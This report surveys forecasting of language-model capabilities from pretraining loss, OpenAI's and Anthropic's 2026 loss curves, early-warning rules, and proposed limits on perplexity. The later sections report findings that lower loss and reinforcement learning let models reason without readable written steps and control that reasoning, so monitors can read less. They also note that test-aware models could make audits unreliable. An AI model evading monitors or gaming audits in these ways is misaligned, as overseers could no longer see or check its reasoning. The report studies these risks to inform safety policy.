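In the forecasts so far, the small and large models have mostly shared a training recipe. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask whether forecasts stay accurate when recipes change. They collected scores for about 7,000 versions of open models, most of them post-trained. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid relating pretraining compute to the score that 98% of models with that compute should fall below. This "capability boundary" describes what good developers achieve with a given amount of compute, and one very unusual model has little effect on it.

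Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, between mid-2024 and early 2025. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, more of the new models scored above the boundary than intended, and the boundary kept rising. Results on instruction following shifted in the same way, but less strongly.

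This is consistent with the study's finding that models without post-training were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics. Post-training therefore had more room to improve mathematics, and a forecast based on pretraining compute goes out of date faster there. The study compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so it tests how well a forecast holds up over time, not how far it can extrapolate beyond that range.

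A new training method can make a forecast fail, as happened with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates ability by having judges compare pairs of models' answers to tests that have become too easy. Judges calibrated on earlier models underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025. The approach had generally worked well on more capable models, so the error probably came more from the new kind of training than from the size of the improvement. A pretraining loss curve would give no warning of such a change, because it happens after pretraining.

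### The forecasting record

The table compares the main forecasts. A "flat task" is one on which the models used in the fit scored at or near chance and a larger model later did clearly better.

| Method | Compute gap | Tasks | Error | Flat task predicted before its rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, coding forecast for GPT-4 | At least 1,000 times | HumanEval without its 15 hardest problems | Small, except on the easiest group | No; every model in the fit could solve every problem |
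| Bhagia and colleagues, model ladder | About 80 and 200 times | 8 multiple-choice tests | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average | No; the lettered format was left out |
| Snell and colleagues, fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times | 4 tests | Onset within 0.1 of the true loss | Yes, on all four, using finished models |
| Wu and Lo, difficulty groups | Varies by task | 3 tests | Caught the rise on MMLU that a sigmoid missed | Partly; they already knew where the rise began |
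| NeuNeu | Up to 5 times, within one run | 66 tasks | 2.0 points on average | No separate result |
| Patel and colleagues, expert solutions | 18 times, within one run | 10 multiple-choice tests | 2.4 points on average | No separate result |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, hints | 1,000 times for Delphi | GSM8K; AIME and a set of expert-level questions for other families | Under 3 points for Delphi; median of 4.3 overall | Yes, on GSM8K, using finished models |
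| Zhang and colleagues, capability boundaries | None; later models with similar compute | 6 benchmarks | Within 2 points of the intended share on four | Not tested |

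## Loss and capability in frontier models from 2022 to 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models and small networks, but OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves for their leading models in November and December 2026. The curves cover four years in which post-training became a major source of ability, so they are a good test of trend divergence, where loss and overall capability change at clearly different rates across model generations.

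### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, its models after pretraining and before post-training. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own codebase. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for newer models, which correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and less than 2.3. These losses are far below the 2.2 at which Du and colleagues' models began to pass exams, but the test text is different, and code is usually more predictable than prose.

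Cotra and Denain analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

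The rate before the bend is an average over an uneven period. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08, roughly as much as the fitted line falls over that whole period. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, but the later GPT-5.2 did not keep that gain.

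Loss therefore doesn't change smoothly across OpenAI's model generations. This doesn't contradict the scaling law, because the 13 models used different training recipes and amounts of compute.

The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR puts it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. A trend line with one bend has four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend), which is a lot for 13 data points.

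### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its test set is small. A small test set makes each loss measurement less precise. But every model was tested on the same text, so a passage that is unusually hard for all of them shifts all the points together and doesn't change the trend. Random error would be more likely to scatter the points than to produce a sustained fall, though it could still affect the estimated slopes, especially after the bend, where the line covers less than a year.

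A change of tokenizer may also have distorted the chart. OpenAI replaced the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a new one for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so it usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If it used 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model that lowered the total loss by 5% would show no improvement per token. Part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 might therefore be due to the new tokenizer, in which case the old rate was higher than 0.022 and the speed-up was smaller than sevenfold. A tokenizer change could explain the steep fall in 2026 only if OpenAI made another one that lowered the loss per token.

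Ord also objects that the test consists only of code. Developers have recently emphasized code more in training, so newer models may have improved more on this test than on text in general. Ivanov replies that for the open models he tested, perplexity on code correlated strongly with perplexity on other text, and that the choice between them hardly affected his results.

This is a good answer to the worry that code ranks models differently from other text, but a weaker one to the worry about the size of the bend. If loss on code fell twice as fast as loss on prose in every model, the two would correlate perfectly, but a chart based on code would exaggerate progress. This possibility should be taken seriously because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that training data shift the relation between losses on different texts. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary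 prose.

According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A similar change at a second company makes it less likely that OpenAI's result comes from a measurement mistake. Ord's point about code could still apply, because Anthropic also tests its models on its own code.

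### Why the loss fell faster

If the bend is real, it could still have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI then had unused compute for several larger training runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

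OpenAI also says that AI now helps with the research. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese account of Pachocki's post and related reports, one researcher said that a key insight behind GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining came from a discussion with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed on their own 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46%. Both explanations could be true, but a backlog of old ideas runs out, while help from AI would probably increase. Pachocki expects that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

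Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from scale and how much from better methods. With the scaling exponent of 0.076 from the first section, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take about nine times the compute if the loss has no floor, and nearly 300 times if the floor is 0.5. Outsiders don't know the floor for OpenAI's code or how much compute each model used.

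Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP per training run, and in many cases far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He was correcting people who had overestimated the compute, which suggests that better data and methods contributed more to these models than outsiders assumed. His statement doesn't show how fast Anthropic's compute has grown.

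### Capability scores at nearly equal loss

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and a comparison of loss with capability scores. The scores come from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, developed the index because single benchmarks become too easy within a year or two and then no longer separate good models from better ones.

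The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of those who answer them at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematical ability. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}},$$

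where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. With $a_j = 1$, a model one unit below the difficulty has a 27% chance of success, and a model one unit above it has a 73% chance. Epoch then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A point on the scale is thus a twentieth of the distance between those two models. It has no meaning as a percentage, and ten points at the top need not be the same gain in usefulness as ten points at the bottom.

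These are Kaplan's figures, as the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |

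OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss, and o3 scores 22 points higher at a loss only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Scores rose ten points across the three Claude models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, with hardly any change in loss.

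Unlike many of the jumps in the earlier sections, this divergence can't be caused by the scoring scale. Stretching or compressing the scale would change the size of the gaps between models, but it couldn't give GPT-4o and o1 the same score or put GPT-4.5 above o3. No curve that assigns one capability score to each loss can fit these models. The scale does affect rates of change, so claims that progress is two or three times faster are less certain than the order of the models.

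The table also allows a rough comparison of the two sources of progress. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher with a loss 0.028 lower. At that ratio, o3's lead of 22 points over GPT-4o would have required the loss to fall by about 0.062. That would take almost three years at OpenAI's old rate, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. This calculation depends on a single pair of models whose post-training also differed somewhat, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

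The table gives no numbers for the Claude losses because comparing them with OpenAI's would be meaningless. Each company measures loss on its own code, as oaoage explains. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that the units differ too, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A change of unit multiplies every slope by the same factor, so the slopes can't be compared directly. It doesn't change the date of a bend or the ratio between the slopes before and after it.

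### The acceleration that came with reasoning models

If post-training caused these gains, overall capability should have started to rise faster when reasoning models appeared in 2024, even though OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI looked for this acceleration in four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked how well they predicted later results, and repeated this with more of the data each time.

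Three of the measures accelerated: the ECI, the mathematics index, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions across these three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

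The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, giving them five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, but also warns that a change is hard to detect because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

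The three measures that accelerated are mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have targeted them. Progress in other fields may have been slower. This pattern is what one would expect if the acceleration came from post-training.

The timing also differed between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at the ECI scores of each company's best models. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid to late 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes, and that Anthropic adopted it later.

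METR's researchers give more weight to AI's help with research as a cause of Anthropic's acceleration. According to 虎嗅网, they estimate that the capability of Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and they think this help was probably an important reason, though they can't exclude others. nostalgebraist objects that nobody used this explanation for OpenAI's similar change in 2024, when coding agents were still poor. The data for individual companies are too sparse to settle the question.

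### Capability at fixed perplexity

Kaplan's comparison covers a few models from two companies. Ivanov estimated the same effect for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to one trillion parameters. He fitted

$$\text{ECI} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot (\text{log-perplexity of the base model}) + \beta_2 \cdot (\text{release date}),$$

with log-perplexity adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the gain per year among models with equally good base models. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

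For comparison, Ivanov calculated that the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era. The ratio of the two rates is 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress would therefore have continued if base models had stopped getting better at prediction, which matters for the proposal to slow AI development by limiting perplexity. The estimate changed most when Ivanov used models from only one laboratory, but the results remained compatible with 52%.

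The 6.9 points should not all be attributed to post-training, because release date stands in for everything except perplexity that improved over those 18 months. Developers may also have chosen pretraining data that taught more useful skills at the same average loss, as the educational web pages did in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments. Errors in measuring perplexity would also inflate the estimate, because they weaken the apparent effect of perplexity. Since later models usually have lower perplexity, some of that effect is then attributed to release date.

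However, the sample leaves out much of the gain from post-training. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the regression can't measure the one-off gain from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model, the gain that separates GPT-4o from o1. Ivanov is also unsure whether his result applies to the leading closed models, especially if developers had to rely on post-training because of a limit on perplexity.

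### Post-training or hidden jumps in pretraining

Two base models with equal loss may not be equally capable. Because of dilution, a jump in a valuable skill can barely change the average loss, and such jumps could in principle explain a trend divergence.

This is unlikely for GPT-4o and o1. Their losses agree to three decimal places, which suggests that OpenAI built both on the same base model or on very similar ones. If the base model was the same, the entire difference in their scores arose after pretraining. The case is less clear for the Claude models, whose losses are only nearly equal, and for the open models, which come from many different training runs.

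The timing is further evidence against a hidden jump in pretraining. There is no particular reason such a jump would coincide with the introduction of reasoning models, or affect mathematics and programming most. If nostalgebraist is right about the two companies, such a jump would also have had to happen at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic a year later, each time just as the company expanded its reinforcement learning.

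The published losses were measured on base models, so they don't reflect the effects of post-training. Measuring the loss of the finished models wouldn't help much, because loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of a given text, while a reasoning model gets many of its correct answers by first writing thousands of tokens of its own. OpenAI says this chain of thought doesn't reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news.

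Post-training may still draw on abilities that the base model already has. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as giving it access to that knowledge. Chen, Huang and colleagues make a similar argument about coverage, since reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the base model sometimes produces. Some of o3's ability was therefore probably latent in its base model, but it could have built up gradually during pretraining rather than in a hidden jump.

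A forecaster who knew the exact loss of GPT-4o's base model, and had fitted a loss-to-task curve to ordinary chat models, would have expected a model with o3's loss to score about 128. The actual score was 149. When the trend differs between generations, forecasts within a generation are therefore wrong too, and forecasters cannot tell from the loss when this will happen.

### Faster loss without a faster index

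In 2026, loss and capability diverged in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times as fast as before, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a corresponding break, according to Techkoll's summary of a 5 December note by METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. If the ratio of index points to loss were the same as between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the new rate of 0.156 a year would correspond to a gain of about 56 index points a year. Epoch's estimate for the best models overall is 16.6 points a year, so a change that large would have been hard to miss.

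The METR note offers a possible explanation. A model's score depends on the quality of its base model and how well it uses additional output tokens, for example to reason or check its work. Models can use many output tokens on both indices. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens until 2025 and mainly in their base models after that, the index could rise at a steady rate while the loss first stalled and then fell quickly. METR has reviewed this note less thoroughly than its full reports.

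An OpenAI study of 10 November, described by 虎嗅网, offers some support. It found that as pretraining loss fell, models became better at complex reasoning without writing out their steps. Loss may therefore track what a model can do without written steps better than what it can do with unlimited writing space. Researchers could test METR's explanation by limiting every model to short answers. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should show a bend in early 2026.

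The indices might also be missing some gains in capability, because they depend on benchmarks where the best models already score near the maximum. METR had written in November that relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure. A third possibility is that the exchange rate from GPT-4.5 is too high, or that part of the fall in loss is specific to code, as Ord suspects.

Loss and capability improved together in at least one Anthropic model. The company's published charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 凤凰网, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a significantly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. One model can't establish a trend, but the result fits the general tendency of better base models to produce better finished ones.

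### Mathematics at a loss of 0.76

Pachocki links the fall in loss to sudden gains in particular abilities. He says transformative skills in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once the loss fell below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for more than a year. According to 虎嗅网, solutions began to appear one after another in the company's internal chat when the loss reached about 0.76.

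This looks like the kind of loss threshold that Du and colleagues proposed, at a far higher level of ability, but the speed of the change in calendar time is weak evidence for one. Reducing the loss from 0.80 to 0.76 takes about three months at the new rate and would have taken nearly two years at the old one, so even an ability that depends gradually on loss would seem to arrive suddenly in 2026. The strict scoring of proofs adds to this apparent suddenness.

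OpenAI was also improving its post-training over the same period, so the published figures can't show how much of the mathematical ability came from the lower loss. It would help to compare the base models at 0.80 and 0.76 after identical post-training, or to compare their success rates over many attempts at the same problems. If the weaker model already solved a few problems in a thousand attempts, the later solutions would have been foreseeable.

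Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate METR measured, going from a loss of 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months. He does not specify which capabilities he expects, and today's tests may not cover them. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

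## How well the gap would work as an alarm

An alarm has to be a rule that someone can write down before the next model exists. The rule must specify what to measure and which value should trigger action. Score, forecast and trend divergence each lead to a different rule.

### Graded scores on dangerous tasks

To use score divergence as an alarm, a developer picks a dangerous task, writes test problems with worked solutions, and chooses a graded score. The alarm goes off if the graded score improves by a set amount from one model to the next while the strict score is still near zero.

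How much warning a developer gets depends on how faint a signal it can afford to detect. The simplest signal is a rare success among many attempts. Suppose the developer wants warning before a model reaches a 10% success rate. If success follows the compounding formula with an exponent of 0.5, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would need four times as many parameters to reach 10%, and one that succeeds 0.01% of the time would need 16 times as many. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the developer would need about 300 attempts at the 1% rate and 30,000 at the 0.01% rate. Both are affordable for short sums. A realistic hacking exercise costs $3,000 an attempt at the low end of the range that van Adrichem and colleagues give, so the attempts would cost about $900,000 and $90 million respectively.

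A developer could use little compute by having the model read a worked solution and recording the probability it gives each step. But those probabilities can rise merely because the model has learned what answers usually look like. To guard against this, the developer could also score plausible wrong solutions and measure how much more probability the model gives the correct one. On the three multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues checked, however, this difference appeared only at about the model size where accuracy rose, so using it would have removed the early warning along with the false alarm.

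The rule would miss some jumps. In Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, the network's answers barely improved until it had nearly finished learning. Veličković and colleagues show that a graded score can even get worse while the ability improves. The biggest weakness, which CSET pointed out, is that nobody can watch the score on a task nobody thought to test.

Outsiders can sample answers from a released model, but they often can't get the probabilities it assigns to a text they choose. A released model may also refuse a dangerous task it could do. The developer, who has the model without its safeguards, is much better placed to apply this rule.

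### Scores outside their forecast

To check for forecast divergence, the developer predicts the next model's score from a curve relating loss to task performance and gives a range that should contain 95% of results. A score outside that range sets off the alarm.

The alarm would usually go off after the jump has begun, because the signal is the task score. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts were off by about 4 points on average. If errors of that size follow a normal distribution, a 95% band extends about 10 points in each direction, so a score forecast to stay at 2% would have to reach 12% to set off the alarm. That is still early if only reliable success at the task is dangerous, but too late if a model can easily retry the task.

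A 95% band leaves out 5% of results by design, so 200 ordinary tasks would cause about ten alarms with every new model even if nothing unusual happened. Real bands would probably cause more false alarms. Lourie, Hu and Cho found predictable curves for only 18 of 46 tasks, and a change in training data or post-training can push many scores out of their bands at once. The developer would then learn that the curves are out of date, which is useful, but not which surprises matter.

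The same curves are more useful if the alarm is based on the forecast itself. A developer who predicts that the next model will solve a quarter of a set of hacking problems can prepare before training it. Van Adrichem and colleagues' forecast across a 1,000-fold compute gap suggests that such predictions are sometimes possible even when the small models almost always fail. They require small models built with the same recipe as the planned large one, and only the company has these for closed models.

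### Breaks in the trend

The trend divergence rule compares each new model's capability score with its loss. The developer calculates how many index points models have usually gained for a given fall in loss, and the alarm goes off when a new model clearly departs from that ratio.

OpenAI's o1 would have set off the alarm at once, since it scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss. But OpenAI could see from the score alone that o1 was better. Comparing the score with loss also showed that the gain came from work done after pretraining, so forecasts based on loss needed replacing.

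Gradual changes take longer to notice. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, but the data behind that estimate include a model from November 2025, 19 months later. The date is also uncertain, because METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. The bend that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham place in February 2026 did not become public until November.

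OpenAI could have noticed that bend earlier, though not immediately. Suppose its models normally lie within 0.03 of the trend in loss, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and the alarm goes off at 0.06. The new trend moves away from the old one by 0.134 a year, so the difference reaches 0.06 after a little over five months.

This kind of alarm also doesn't identify which ability is involved. If capability rises without a fall in loss, the developer has reason to look at post-training. If loss falls without a rise in capability, as in 2026, the base model may have abilities that the benchmarks don't reveal, or the measurement may be wrong. Either way, the sensible response is to test a broad range of abilities. The results in mathematics came during the fast fall in loss, but the two curves gave no reason to expect them in mathematics rather than biology.

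### Counting the false alarms

Even a fairly accurate alarm is unreliable when the events it predicts are rare. Suppose a developer watches 200 tasks, ten of which will jump in the next model, and the alarm catches 80% of the jumps but also goes off for 20% of the other tasks. It would catch eight jumps and raise 38 false alarms, so only eight of its 46 alarms would be correct.

A second check can help. The one in the table has the same error rates as the first. All the numbers are invented, and the fractions are averages over many such cases.

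| Rule | Jumps caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8 | 38 | 17% |
| Both must agree, with independent errors | 6.4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Both must agree, but half the first check's false alarms always fool the second | 6.4 | 22.8 | 22% |
| Either is enough | 9.6 | 68.4 | 12% |

Requiring agreement removes four-fifths of the false alarms if the errors are independent, but it also misses more jumps. The third row is probably more realistic for two graded scores, because a model that has learned the answer format will do better on both. A better second check uses a different kind of evidence, such as fine-tuning the model on the task or testing the component skills. In Howe's copying experiments, such a check removed all ten false alarms.

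The result also depends on how common jumps are, which nobody knows in advance. If only two of the 200 tasks were going to jump, about 4% of the first check's alarms would be correct. That might still be acceptable. With ten jumps, the developer investigates fewer than six alarms for each jump caught, which is worthwhile if an investigation takes a week and the missed ability could cause a disaster, but not if every alarm halts a training run.

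### A limit on the loss itself

Pachocki proposes using the loss level itself as the warning, without waiting for a divergence. His next warning level is a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects capabilities he can't yet name. He also expects today's main methods of auditing models to become less reliable as models become more aware that they are being tested.

He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning. He hopes that agreement on the first limit would lead to a framework for later ones.

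OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, support the proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their call for limits, with safeguards required before each step up. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026), they also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

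A rule based on loss has a clear advantage over one based on task scores, because developers can forecast loss well and measure it throughout training. A 1% error in a forecast of 0.70 is 0.007, which would shift the predicted date by only about 16 days at OpenAI's 2026 rate of progress. A developer could therefore predict when a run would cross the limit and stop it beforehand.

The choice of 0.68 to 0.70 has much less evidence to support it. Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress, mainly the mathematical results that began at about 0.76. One group of abilities appearing at one value can't show how far away the next group is. The range could be too low, which would put the limit after the danger, or nothing special might happen there.

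### Which abilities appear at which loss

Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, and this is the weakest part of the proposal. If nobody could predict that advanced mathematics would appear at a loss of 0.76, there is little reason to trust predictions about what will appear at 0.69.

People had tried to derive abilities from loss. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains the "Direct Approach" that Barnett and Besiroglu published in 2023. It asks how long a text has to be before an ideal judge can tell that a model rather than a person wrote it. Each token gives the judge a little evidence, on average about as much as the model's excess loss, $L - L_\infty$. A judge who wants odds of $K$ to one therefore needs roughly

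$$n \approx \frac{\ln K}{L - L_\infty}$$

tokens. For odds of 100 to one, an excess loss of 0.1 gives the model away after 46 tokens, and an excess of 0.001 after 4,600, about the length of a short paper.

Liu concluded that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global economic output. Less than three years later, OpenAI had a model producing groundbreaking mathematics. The calculation assumed that training methods would stay the same, and it required that nobody could tell the model from a scientist over a whole paper. A model that good can presumably do science, but a model can do valuable science long before that. The Direct Approach estimates the loss at which an ability would be practically guaranteed, but an alarm should be set at the loss where the ability first appears.

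Yudkowsky's objection has at least one partial answer. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that lowering a base model's loss reliably makes the finished model better at working without written reasoning. draganover calls on all the leading laboratories to publish, as OpenAI has, how loss relates to the length of task their models can do this way.

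This ability matters for safety because a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. Pachocki and colleagues' *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports the same effect of loss. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The study calls both measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but concludes that monitoring will get harder as models improve.

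Lower loss weakens the method developers rely on to monitor their models, so it makes sense to replace that method before going much lower. This is a better argument for a limit on loss than the unnamed capabilities at 0.69. But some changes in network design also improve reasoning without written steps, so a developer could stay above the limit and still lose much of its ability to monitor its models.

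### Objections to the limit and replies

Pachocki himself names four difficulties: comparing laboratories, the distance between loss and tests that developers can act on, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown floor. Critics raised more within days.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token of Anthropic's models. If it used 20% more tokens for the same text, a model that predicted the text as well as OpenAI's model at 0.76 would have a loss of 0.63, already past the proposed range. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam replied that the proposal wasn't yet specific and that adjusting for the tokenizer was easy. Davidmanheim answered that a good-faith proposal wouldn't leave competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to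 be fair.

The technical problem of comparing loss between companies looks solvable. Bits per byte would remove most of the difference between tokenizers. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. In *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz argues that comparable numbers aren't needed at first, because the path of loss within one company's models matters more. Tracking that path is enough for an alarm inside one company, but a common limit across companies needs comparable numbers.

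Gaming is harder to rule out. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity with little harm to the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy on a given test set, but thinks most other plausible metrics are easier to game. Larsen and colleagues suggest having auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the company has hidden.

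Even honest auditors might disagree about what counts as gaming the measurement. A company could have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in hidden tokens, and either change could raise the ordinary next-token loss. Developers have no reason to distort the measurement if nobody acts on the alarm, but a binding limit would give them one. The historical link between loss and ability might therefore weaken as soon as the limit took effect.

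Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that developers who can't lower the loss will put more into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief quotes him. The OpenAI study gives one reason to take this seriously, since reinforcement learning can make written reasoning easier for a model to control. A limit meant to protect monitoring could therefore weaken it by pushing developers toward reinforcement learning.

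Ivanov's result for open-weight models implies that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and he adds that this might even be the right amount. Larsen and colleagues, however, find it plausible that post-training alone could already turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They still favour the proposal because they think a rule that covers only pretraining is a problem mainly if it crowds out broader rules, and that having any standard would make it easier to add the missing parts.

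A limit on loss also allows better training methods to accumulate unused. Stein-Perlman warns that if these methods were stolen, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. Larsen and colleagues say a company could catch up very fast if it broke the limit or once the limit ended, but they note that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some such backlog. If a limit delays an ability by a year and developers later make up the lost ground in two months, people get more time to prepare but then face much faster change. Whether this is better overall depends on how they use the extra time. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict the development of new pretraining methods too.

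No one has specified what evidence would justify crossing the limit, either. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and prefers caps on compute or mandatory delays before deployment. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until developers have agreed on rules. They disagree about how to slow AI development, and a limit could do that even if 0.69 has no special meaning, but the proposal is much weaker as a warning of particular abilities.

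### Re-testing after a fixed increase in compute

Under an older safeguard, a developer repeats its tests for dangerous abilities each time *effective compute* has grown by a fixed factor, so it doesn't need to predict which abilities will appear. Effective compute includes better methods as well as more computation, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice as much. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 set the factor at four, and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, set it at two. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for six, with further tests for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. All three companies have since rewritten these documents, so the figures describe only the original versions.

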